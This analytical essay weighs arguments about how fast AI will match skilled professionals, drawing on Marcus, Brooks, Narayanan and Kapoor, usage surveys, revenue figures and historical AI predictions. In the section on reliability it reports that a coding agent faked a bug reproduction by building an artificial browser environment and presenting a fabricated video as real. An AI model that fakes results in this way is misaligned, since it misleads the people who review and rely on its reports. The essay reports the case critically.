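In an April 2026 article, Marcus calls Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, and argues that symbolic software made it better, not scaling (training larger models on more data). At the centre of the agent is a conventional program with 486 branch points, nested 12 levels deep, which uses the kind of if-then logic that AI researchers wrote decades ago. Marcus also counts DeepMind's AlphaFold and AlphaProof as neurosymbolic, meaning that they combine neural networks with symbolic methods.

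A scaffold affects how well an agent works, but this account gives it too much credit. Programmers have had if-then rules since the beginning of computing, and no set of rules could write software on request until someone connected it to an LLM. In an email that Marcus published, the computer scientist Cal Newport observed that the model behind the Erdős result did not use the intricate scaffolding that most such mathematical tools use. The Claude Sonnet models improved with almost no change in pretraining results, which fits Marcus's view that larger pretraining runs do not explain all of the progress. But reinforcement learning, which trains the neural network itself, is a more likely cause of that improvement than symbolic rules.

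Other researchers reject the proposed remedy of adding hand-crafted, symbolic elements to neural networks. Scientific American quotes Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, as calling this "probably a mistake". Sutton is known for the "bitter lesson" that general learning methods with more computing power tend to beat human-designed knowledge. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called such neurosymbolic approaches incompatible with the way neural networks learn.

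Marcus does not claim to have a finished alternative. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he praised a hybrid system that used nearly a hundred times less energy, but added that it was built for one purpose and that the approach was "not a panacea".

Marcus's view of deep learning, the technique behind LLMs, has changed less than his praise for Claude Code might suggest. In 2018 he was already saying that researchers should keep it as one tool among many. When someone on X asked why he saw the labs' use of symbolic tools as a failure, he replied that he didn't; he regards it as a vindication. In July 2024, in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) predicted that generative AI would "soon flame out", though not disappear. That forecast did badly over the next two years, when AI companies' revenue multiplied.

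Opponents have also simplified Marcus's claim that AI was "hitting a wall". He recalled in Fortune (2025) that LeCun had joked that cars with AI driving assistance weren't hitting walls either, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". In that essay, Marcus claims that adding data and computing power alone will stop yielding worthwhile gains, so progress from other sources does not refute him. METR's estimate that OpenAI's pretraining has improved much faster since the start of 2026 is harder to reconcile with this claim, although better algorithms may explain the improvement.

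Most of what Marcus published in October and November 2026 was about stock markets, AI companies' finances and the harm AI does. A crash in AI shares would confirm some of those warnings, but it would not show that neural networks generalise badly.

### Training where answers are easy to check

Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reports that the technique is therefore harder to use in creative writing, philosophy and ethics, where people disagree about which answers are right. Strategy, management and much legal advice have a similar problem, since their results may take years to appear and depend on many other things.

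This would keep AI below the level of skilled people only if developers lack a good training signal for judgement tasks and the skill that models gain from mathematics and code does not carry over to those tasks. The second condition is Marcus's weak claim about generalisation, applied to whole fields of work. People who train as mathematicians often get better at analysing other problems. If LLMs did too, the lack of a signal for judgement tasks would matter much less.

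In a comparison that appears in Marcus's newsletter, Newport likened OpenAI to the drunk who looks for lost keys under the streetlight because the light is better there. He reasoned that a company with a generally brilliant model would show it off by automating work that businesses pay for, rather than mathematics, which is a tiny market. The choice of mathematics is suggestive but not strong evidence that OpenAI lacks such a model, since a company might choose it because outsiders can verify a proof more easily than an improvement in a client's marketing.

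If the argument is right, AI should pull ahead on verifiable tasks and lag on judgement tasks. This is mostly what happened in 2026. The most impressive results were in mathematics and code, and METR found models weaker on judgement tasks.

GDPval is the best evidence against this argument. Its professional tasks have no automatic check, yet the judges usually preferred the AI's work. Either skill learned from checkable work has spread to other tasks, or developers have found other ways to train models on office documents, such as paying experts to grade them. Either explanation would weaken the argument. However, a judge who compares two business plans can see which is clearer and more thorough, but not which would make money. A model trained on such comparisons could become very good at writing plans that experts like without becoming equally good at business.

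METR's assessment of Anthropic may be a better test of the argument from checkable rewards. If AI caused the near-doubling of the company's pace, it must be good at judgement tasks as well as coding. If the cause was extra computing power or a one-off gain, the assessment does not weaken the argument.

Even if this argument holds, it supports only the claim that AI won't match skilled people soon. Expert grading is slower and more expensive than running a test on code, but companies with billions to spend can buy a lot of it.

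### Reliability and context

Brooks's other two laws concern AI outside the laboratory. One is that most successful AI products have a person somewhere who makes up for their mistakes. A search engine can succeed even when seven of its ten links are useless, because the user picks out the good ones. Sometimes the customer doesn't know that people are involved. Brooks says that remote workers for one chain of supermarkets without checkouts spent an hour or more per customer watching video to work out what was in the basket. The other law is that, outside a controlled setting, there are always rare cases that take decades to find and fix.

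He contrasts chess, where a computer can know every piece and every legal move, with open settings such as a road. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across much of the city. The driverless taxis of Waymo, a Google company, can treat a dark signal as a stop sign, but sometimes they ask a remote worker to confirm. The taxis got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for help at once that a backlog formed and stationary taxis blocked intersections. On an ordinary day, a passenger would have had no reason to suspect how much the service depended on those workers.

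Office work has rare cases of its own, and some errors are hard to spot. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to reproduce a software bug. Codex produced a convincing video of the feature working before a certain code change and failing after it. Luu suspected something was wrong, tried it by hand, and found that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to fake the result. A less experienced reviewer might well have accepted the video.

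Jobs also depend on knowledge that nobody writes into a task description. Fowler, who writes about software development, quotes a colleague who surveyed how teams use agents. According to the colleague, a small team that sits together can make almost anything work because its members know what to check and how much freedom to give the agent, but two hundred people cannot share context that way. A new employee would pick up much of this knowledge over several months. Brooks points out that an LLM has no lasting memory beyond the text it is given, and thinks developers will have to add one, probably along with continuous updating of the model. He once expected conversational systems with long-term context to be in use by 2025, and now says he was too optimistic.

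If reliability and context are the main obstacles, companies that replace people outright should often have to bring some back. In early 2024, the payments company Klarna said AI agents were doing the work of 700 customer service staff. It had also frozen hiring, but by spring 2025 it was hiring people again. The low score on the Remote Labor Index also fits this explanation, because those jobs had to meet a client's requirements, while GDPval's judges only had to prefer one piece of work to another. But Klarna's agents and the systems Marcus cited in April are behind the best available now, and developers are improving reliability.

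The need for human supervision is also a weaker obstacle than it sounds. Luu caught a coding agent in a fabrication but went on to use agents heavily, because the work they got right was worth the effort of checking. If one accountant can supervise agents that do the work of ten, nine accountants may lose their jobs even though the agents have not matched a skilled accountant. Skilled people also make mistakes, and rely on editors, auditors and colleagues to catch them.

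Brooks judges driverless taxis mainly by how often a person has to intervene, because that rate determines whether they can make a profit. The same measure would suit office agents. At Google DeepMind, 88% of code changes still needed a person, which is high for a field where checking is relatively easy.

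## The case that the ability is real but its effects will be slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect AI to change skilled work slowly, but their argument could hold even if Marcus and Brooks are wrong about the limits of neural networks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they compared AI to electricity and the internet and expected its largest economic and social effects to take decades, because people, firms and laws change slowly. That September, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they wrote that people should not adopt their view because a new model disappoints or abandon it because of a breakthrough.

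In November 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and another AI researcher, Rishi Bommasani, announced a nonprofit called STABL to study what holds AI's effects back. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capability to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which the first essay hardly discussed, but still think the pace of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than the pace of technical progress will.

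### From invention to reorganised work

In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the path from a new method to its economic effects into four stages. The limits in this table come from the slides and the essay.

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Researchers crowding around the same ideas, cost of computing | Benchmarks |
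| Products | A code editor with AI | Unreliability, safety, knowledge that nobody has written down | Trials with working professionals |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Time to learn | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Changes to organisations, laws and norms | Economic statistics |

Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about the limits on invention have held up worst. They pointed out that AI researchers tend to concentrate on popular ideas and had neglected neural networks for decades. But capability has risen faster since reasoning models arrived in 2024, even though nothing has replaced the basic design of language models. Narayanan and Kapoor say their conclusion does not depend on the invention stage, because AI's benefits and harms come mostly from its use.

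Turning a model into a product takes longer when its mistakes can do harm. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving produced better data and the data improved the driving. This took more than two decades because developers could not safely let a car that drove badly practise in traffic. The problem is milder for office agents, but an agent that learns customer service by trial and error will annoy real customers, and much of what it needs to know is known only to employees. That knowledge differs between firms, and privacy rules may prevent them from sharing it, so developers may have to repeat the training many times.

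Early adoption depends on how fast people learn to use a new tool. A company can release a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but they may not use its best features. Nearly a year after OpenAI put reasoning models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as evidence of slow diffusion. But they also report that use of these models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically, so a change to the product quickly removed much of this barrier.

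The last stage, adaptation, is usually the slowest. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity hardly affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole buildings around production lines, and then had to hire, train and manage workers differently too. Institutions can take even longer. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

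AI may also speed up the wrong part of a process. It could help researchers find promising drugs, but clinical trials would still take years. If a drug needs four years of discovery and eight of trials, instant discovery would shorten the wait by only a third. In law, faster writing may just produce more documents for the other side to answer.

Kapoor and colleagues treat such bottlenecks as problems to solve. They ask, for example, what prevents drug developers from doing more testing in computer simulations. The forecast of slow effects therefore depends partly on politics, since reform could make the effects arrive sooner even if models stopped improving.

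### Whether better AI would shorten the wait

All four stages could take time without taking decades. An IMF (2025) magazine article says that productivity gains from computing came much faster than those from steam, and concludes that societies have become better at using new technologies. If that improvement has continued, electricity is a poor guide to AI's timetable. Generative AI also reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time personal computers took, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to such comparisons, because computers were expensive while chatbots cost little to try, and because many people who have tried a chatbot use it lightly.

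Agents are a bigger challenge to the comparison with electricity. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that firms would find a "drop-in remote worker" much easier to adopt than earlier AI tools. Electric motors were most useful in a new kind of factory, but an agent could use the browser, spreadsheets and accounting system a firm already has, and take instructions in ordinary language from an existing manager. If this is right, firms have had to reorganise around AI mostly because it wasn't capable enough to fit into their existing work.

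Programming is the closest thing to a test of the reply about agents, since coding agents work on the same files and run the same tests as programmers do. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that about 81% of US computer programmers use generative AI at work, among the highest rates of any occupation. But even at Google DeepMind, people had to steer or contribute to most code changes. In other occupations, a drop-in AI worker would still need access to confidential files, and someone would have to answer for its mistakes. When firms hire people, they handle these problems through contracts, references and, if necessary, courts. So the reply is strong against the comparison with factories but weaker where law or liability is the obstacle.

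Narayanan and Kapoor go beyond the historical comparison and write that improvements in capability won't overcome the barriers to diffusion. A simple model from Bick and colleagues suggests that this is only partly true. In the model, a worker uses AI for a task if the productivity gain exceeds that worker's cost of adopting it, such as the effort of learning. Better AI increases the gain, so more workers find it worthwhile. A worker who gave up on an unreliable chatbot may well return when it improves, but no improvement removes an employer's ban on putting client data into chatbots.

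Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote to their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Kapoor and colleagues have run their first tests of whether agents can do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. The team plans to repeat the tests with newer models.

### How much work people do with AI

The best figures on use come from Bick and colleagues' quarterly survey of about 5,000 American adults. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of US work hours assisted by generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. The share had been 5.2% in early 2026, according to TechInformed, and was back down to 5.3% in August, according to Harvard University, so it varies a good deal between rounds. The share of workers using generative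 AI for their jobs also fell, from 45% in May to 40.5% in August. With roughly 3,500 workers in each round, that drop is probably too large to be sampling error alone, but a single round cannot show that adoption has started to decline.

Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

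Workers in the survey also estimated how much time AI saved them. Their estimates equaled 1.6% of all work hours in late 2024 and 2.1% in August 2026. Over the same period, the time saved per hour of AI use rose only from about 23 minutes to 24, though the models improved greatly. Workers may be bad at estimating this, but a nearly constant saving per hour of use is what one would expect if most of them were still using AI for the same few things.

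Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use generative AI, but even for the task where its use is most common, reading documents for technical information, only 61% of the people who do the task use AI for it. People who do the same task mostly have access to similar AI, so capability alone cannot explain why some use it and others don't. Skill and habit seem to matter, since experienced users apply AI to more of their tasks. Clerical workers use AI less than predictions based on its capability would suggest, perhaps because of privacy rules or weaker technical skills.

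The time savings are uneven too. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 American adults in summer 2026. Most workers (55%) did not use AI regularly, while the 9% who said it saved them at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. Those 9% may have learned to use AI well, in which case others could catch up, or they may have jobs that suit it. There is also little sign of reorganised work. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) found that even among frequent users, most reported no change in how much they collaborate, though they spent less time searching and writing.

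Bick and colleagues estimate AI's effect on the whole economy by multiplying three numbers for each task: its share of all work, the share of workers who use AI for it, and the productivity gain when they do. If a task makes up 10% of all work, half the people who do it use AI, and AI makes those people 40% more productive, output rises by 2%. If better AI doubles the gain to 80%, output rises by 4% with no new users. Slow adoption therefore reduces the effect of better models but does not eliminate it.

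These surveys may also miss some of the work agents do. They count the hours a worker spends using AI, so an agent that works alone for three hours after five minutes of instructions might add only five minutes to the total. As agents improve, hours of use could become a worse measure of how much work AI does.

### Revenue, investment and a possible bubble

Spending on AI has grown much faster than the hours people spend using it. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. According to Todd, the two companies had already reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* expected the largest AI company to be earning only $38 billion a year in September, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. This counts against the view that all forms of diffusion will be slow.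 Still, $100 billion is only about 0.3% of US GDP, and some of it comes from customers abroad.

Revenue is not profit, and companies are spending heavily before they know how much customers will pay. TechInformed reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together had $412 billion in capital spending in 2025, about 1.31% of US GDP. That is about four times the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026, although not all of the spending was for AI. The Federal Reserve note that includes the spending figure contains no claim that the investment has yet paid off for the economy as a whole.

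Whether such spending is reckless depends largely on how fast AI revenue grows. At 50% a quarter, revenue would be about five times as high after a year, but at 10% it would be only about one and a half times as high, and many of the new data centres could have trouble earning back their cost.

An investment bubble can form around a technology that really is improving, as one did around Britain's railways. Suppose investors pay prices that make sense only if a company's revenue doubles every year for three years, growing to eight times its original size. If each doubling takes two years instead, revenue will be about 2.8 times as large after three years. That would be excellent growth for almost any business, but the investors would still have paid far too much. Investors can also lose money if several companies sell equally good models, because prices fall and customers keep most of the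 benefit.

A crash in AI investment would not make existing models less capable, but it could slow the development of later ones, since the companies need money for computing power. A crash would therefore be some evidence that the capability trend will slow, but very little evidence that AI cannot do what tests and users have already shown it can do.

### Jobs, and why their survival proves little

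Todd writes that AI has not had large effects on total employment or GDP so far. The best-known evidence that AI has reduced employment concerns young workers.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to compare employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen relative to that of other workers, including older people in the same occupations. This comparison can rule out a slump that hits all young workers equally, but it is less able to rule out one that mainly hits beginners in exposed occupations, for example because firms that had hired too many people then recruited fewer office staff.

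A working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta found a smaller effect across the wider economy. According to TechInformed, it reports gains in labour productivity that vary by sector and only limited job losses overall in the near term. Both findings can be true, because beginners in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce. Firms can also hire fewer beginners without shrinking if fewer of their existing staff leave, so a study of total employment could miss an early effect of AI.

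Estimates of AI's effect on jobs also depend on how researchers measure exposure. Bick and colleagues found that common exposure scores explain between 5% and 53% of the differences in AI use across occupations, depending on the score. They also think measures built from chatbot logs are probably inaccurate, and name a 2026 paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues among those that use them. Random errors in measuring exposure usually make a real effect look smaller, so a study that finds no effect is weaker evidence against one than it seems.

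Jobs can survive even where AI can do all the work, because firms may not have adopted it or the law may require a person to sign off. Cheaper work can also bring in more customers. If AI makes accountants 25% more productive and lower prices lead clients to order 25% more accounting, no accountant loses a job. Employment of radiologists is set to grow for decades, and Narayanan notes that this does not seem to be because they outperform AI at anything in particular. The lack of mass unemployment is therefore weak evidence about what AI can do, but if it continued past August 2027, it would be strong evidence against Suleyman's forecast of full automation.

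### The factual disputes

Some of the disagreement between the three positions comes from their different standards and deadlines. The rest concerns matters of fact:

- Does skill at verifiable tasks carry over to judgement tasks? Marcus doubts it, and Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between the two kinds of task.
- How much of Anthropic's recent acceleration did AI cause, and will it last?
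- Can developers make agents reliable in rare and messy cases without years of learning in each industry?
- Can agents fit into existing organisations, or will most of the gains have to wait until firms reorganise?
- How far can better AI shorten the delays outside it, such as clinical trials and changes to the law? People who expect superintelligence soon often assume that it will overcome them, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that many of these limits are, and should be, beyond AI's control.
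- Is AI's share of work growing slowly, as the survey of working hours suggests, or quickly, as the revenue figures suggest?
- Did AI cause the relative fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations, and will the effect spread to experienced workers?

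## Predictions made before chatbots and what became of them

People disagreed as early as the 1950s about whether a machine's skill at well-defined problems would carry over to messy ones. The founders of AI research thought it would, and some gave dates. Most of those dates have passed, so we can check which forecasters were wrong and how.

### Simon, Minsky and the first deadlines

The best-known early forecasts come from *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), a talk that Herbert Simon gave at a banquet in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, had written it with his fellow AI pioneer Allen Newell. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints their four predictions for the next ten years:

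- A computer would be "the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it.
- A computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having "considerable aesthetic value".
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about such programs.

The chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Early computer proofs may have fulfilled the second prediction, depending on what counts as important, but the mathematical results of 2026 certainly did, 59 years after the deadline. The other two predictions are too vague to score because Simon did not say which critics he meant or how to count theories.

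Simon distinguished well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by known methods, from ill-structured ones, such as drafting a sick-leave policy or judging a school system. This is close to the distinction between verifiable tasks and judgement tasks. He believed that computers using heuristics, or rules of thumb, had begun to solve ill-structured problems. But most of his examples had results that were easy to check, including programs that told the letter A from the letter O, proved theorems in logic and played checkers.

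Simon also predicted that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date this to 1965, but *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) traces it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980. Simon was badly wrong about capability, but he treated employment as a separate question. In the same passage, he expected people to keep many jobs, especially those involving rough physical surroundings or face-to-face service, because machines would have less of an advantage there.

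Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". In 1970, Life magazine attributed a bolder prediction to him, that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky strongly denied having said it. The article is also an unreliable source. It gave Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald" and reported that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor was able to explore the moon for months.

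The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in about 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date back sixteen years, guessing that an "ultraintelligent machine" would arrive in 1994, give or take ten years.

Machine translation shows how the early optimism collapsed. Researchers soon built mechanical dictionaries that translated text word by word, and many thought a full system was close. The linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel later explained that researchers had solved many problems, but only the simplest. In 1966 an official report found that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text, and the US government stopped funding the work. A critical report in 1973 led Britain to end support for AI research at all but two universities.

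Investment returned in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to a narrow problem. One saved the computer maker DEC an estimated $40 million a year. Muehlhauser concludes that this boom was mostly about narrow commercial products, although people often cite it as a second failed promise of human-level AI. He places the peak of hype about human-level AI in a single period, from 1956 to 1973.

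Even then, not everyone in the field shared the famous optimists' views. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI. According to *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, one of them expected adult-level AI in 10 years, 16 chose 20 years, 20 chose 50 years and 26 chose more than 50. The 20-year prediction expired in 1992 and the 50-year prediction in 2022. The most common answer, more than 50 years, came from about 41% of those who answered and has not yet proved wrong.

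### What Dreyfus got wrong

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the best-known sceptic of the period. In a report for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), he described a pattern of dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulty. He noted that the chess program by Simon, Newell and a colleague had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960, and that no program could yet play "even amateur chess". In 1967 he lost to MacHack, a chess program developed at MIT.

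Journalists later wrote that Dreyfus had said no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old at chess. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, traced this story to a sentence in which Dreyfus described a 1960 game but made no prediction. Dreyfus did, however, list chess among "uncomputable games", and Martin and Williams found a gap in his reasoning.

A computer cannot search every possible game of chess, because there are at least 10^120 of them, and no known formula gives the winning move, as one does for the matchstick game nim. That seemed to leave rules of thumb for discarding bad moves, and Dreyfus argued that nobody could turn an expert's skill into such rules. Deep Blue also used a database of 700,000 grandmaster games, favouring moves that had worked in them. This let its programmers use experts' judgement without writing it down as rules.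 Dreyfus may have been right about what experts can put into words, but he had not considered this way of building a chess program.

Dreyfus made a larger mistake about language. He counted translating natural languages among the activities he called "totally intractable" for digital computers, yet chatbots running on digital computers now translate well. Muehlhauser points out that by "digital computer" Dreyfus often meant one programmed with the methods of his day, and judges his criticism of those methods largely correct. Dreyfus went wrong when he extended that criticism to every program a digital computer could run. The strong form of Marcus's argument about neural networks failed in a similar way in 2026.

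### Armstrong and Sotala's study, and its error

Researchers searched the literature for AI predictions made since 1950 and found 257, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range. They then tested whether the predictions fit two popular jokes about AI forecasters.

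Armstrong and Sotala tested two jokes about AI predictions. The first is that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 gave a date within five years of the expected death, so this joke has little support. The second is that AI is always about twenty years away. It has more support, since 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

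Their most quoted finding was that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts' predictions. It came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, discovered that they had misread a column recording how each person reached a prediction as a record of who was an expert. Some people, including Brooks, therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake, and Armstrong recalculated the figures:

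| Group | AI 10–25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Of the groups, the people working on general AI were the most optimistic. They may have known more, or optimists may have been more likely to choose that work. The sample is also poor. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the predictions in a cleaned-up version of it came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists, and one writer's series of interviews.

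Even a perfect record of past predictions would be of little use in judging whether human-level AI is close now. Until a technology arrives, every prediction that it would already be here is wrong, whether it is one year away or a hundred, so past failures cannot help us tell these two cases apart.

The record is more useful for judging forecasting methods. Armstrong and Sotala argue that experts judge well when they get quick feedback and can break a problem into parts. Most of the people in their collection had no feedback, and some reported only a feeling. A date that rests only on an expert's intuition therefore deserves wide error bars. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are better in this respect, because they extrapolate measured trends and their deadlines are close enough to test soon.

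Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress by "grind", meaning steady work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. People can forecast grind fairly well but rarely know when an insight will come. Forecasts for 2027 therefore depend on current methods being nearly good enough. If Marcus is right that AI needs radical advances, extrapolating the trend will give the wrong date.

### Radiology: the scan and the job

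In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Hospitals kept training radiologists. Deena Mousa (2025) reported in the magazine Works in Progress that US programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology training posts that year. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since Hinton's remark. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

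The evidence on images is more favourable to him. Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the full results of a Swedish randomised trial of breast-cancer screening in about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI cut the work of reading scans by 44%. This is strong evidence that AI helps radiologists read mammograms, which are one of many kinds of image they interpret. However, the trial did not test whether AI alone reads mammograms better than radiologists do.

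Even a large reduction in the time spent reading scans need not reduce the number of radiologists. If reading takes half of a radiologist's day, cutting that time by 44% frees 22% of the day. A 28% increase in work would use all of it. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would have been poor even if he had been right about AI's ability to read scans, because it also depended on reading being nearly the whole job and on demand not growing.

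### Self-driving cars

Brooks keeps a chart of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that major executives made by 2017. Eighteen of the predictions had deadlines in or before 2025. By his count in January 2026, none of the eighteen had come true, even late.

The plans behind such promises were serious. In May 2018 Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 minivans for its driverless fleet. In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?* (Lee, 2025), the journalist Timothy B. Lee recalls his excitement about self-driving. He had started covering the industry more closely because he thought large-scale service was near, and he writes that the mood in AI in early 2025 felt much like the mood in self-driving in 2018. Estimates reproduced by Brooks put Waymo's fleet at about 1,800 cars in five US cities by August 2025, or 3% of the maximum announced in 2018.

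The service is real, though, and growing. Waymo promised to add five more cities in 2026. Midway through that year, Brooks (*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, 2026) expected it to succeed, although it had pulled back from driving on freeways in May after several safety incidents. Cruise was the first company with a regular service in central San Francisco. After one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, its owner, General Motors, suspended operations in late 2023 and closed the company a year later.

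The essay *self driving car bets* disputes that experts in general were wildly overoptimistic. According to the essay, most experts and people in technology thought the cars were unlikely to be ready by 2023. Investors could reasonably fund a project they did not expect to succeed on time. As in 1972, the most prominent forecasts may have been a poor guide to what the field believed.

Whether the promises have come true in San Francisco depends on what "driverless" means. Engineers call a car level 4 if it never needs a person to take over within a supported area and in suitable conditions, and level 5 if it has no such limits. Waymo's cars still rely on remote workers, and Brooks reports a belief that they need this help every few miles. Gig workers also earn about $20 for jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. Brooks therefore does not consider the cars truly driverless.

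A careful definition can prevent arguments over whether a prediction came true. Coding Horror's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* describes a $10,000 bet between the programmers Jeff Atwood and John Carmack on whether level 5 cars will be commercially available to passengers in major cities by 1 January 2030. Carmack bet that they will be. He could still lose even if Waymo operates in fifty cities by then, because the cars must be level 5.

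### Brooks's predictions of 2018

Brooks published his own list on 1 January 2018 and promised to review it every year until 2050. In *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018), he observed that people tend to underestimate how long adoption takes after a technology has been shown to work. These are some of the results by mid-2026:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning, 2023–2027 | Brooks counts LLMs, which arrived on time but which he had not foreseen |
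| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities, not before 2028 | Almost certainly right |
| A driverless taxi with free choice of stops in one major US city, not before 2032 | Waymo offered something close by the end of 2024, with remote human help |
| A robot that helps old people physically in several ways, not before 2028 | Almost certainly right, with no reliable demonstration of even one way |
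| Electric cars at 30% of US car sales, not before 2027 | Right, with a share below 8.5% in 2025 |
| A conversational agent with long-term context in use by 2025 | Too optimistic |
| A major city reserves a large area for driverless cars, 2027–2031 | No city had plans, so the later date is in danger |

Brooks concludes that he did well and was, if anything, a little too optimistic. That is mostly fair for robots and cars, and his list was far more accurate than the executives' promises. But many of his predictions say only that something will happen "no earlier than" a given date, so they are correct if it hasn't happened by then. His electric-car prediction, for example, counts as a success even though sales were far below 30%.

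His scoring of "driverless" is also uneven. In 2026 he relaxed the definition for the fifty-city prediction to include services with remote helpers, and was still right. If he had applied the same definition to the 2032 prediction, Waymo would have come very close to proving him wrong by eight years. His one other reason for not counting Waymo is that it often chooses where to pick passengers up and drop them off.

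His biggest miss in AI concerned language models. He correctly expected the next big thing to come from published work, and the key paper behind LLMs appeared in June 2017. But at the start of 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release, he still thought the next big thing might be neurosymbolic AI. Counting LLMs as something "beyond deep learning" is also generous, since they are deep neural networks. His 2018 list correctly prepared readers for slow progress in robotics, but it gave no warning that programs would soon write essays and code.

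### Errors that recur

The optimists repeatedly assumed that a first success was representative of the whole problem. Fortune magazine called this the "first-step fallacy" in 1982. Word-by-word translation, a car that handles ordinary streets and a program that reads one kind of scan all came well before systems that could do the whole job, because the remaining cases were harder. Brooks describes much the same mistake in his first law.

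Sceptics have more often gone wrong by assuming that future systems would work like current ones. Dreyfus did not foresee programs that learn from millions of examples of human judgement, and Brooks did not foresee how far an existing method would improve with more training. Similarly, outside AI, Brooks made no prediction about SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose total launches then rose from 46 to 582 in eight years.

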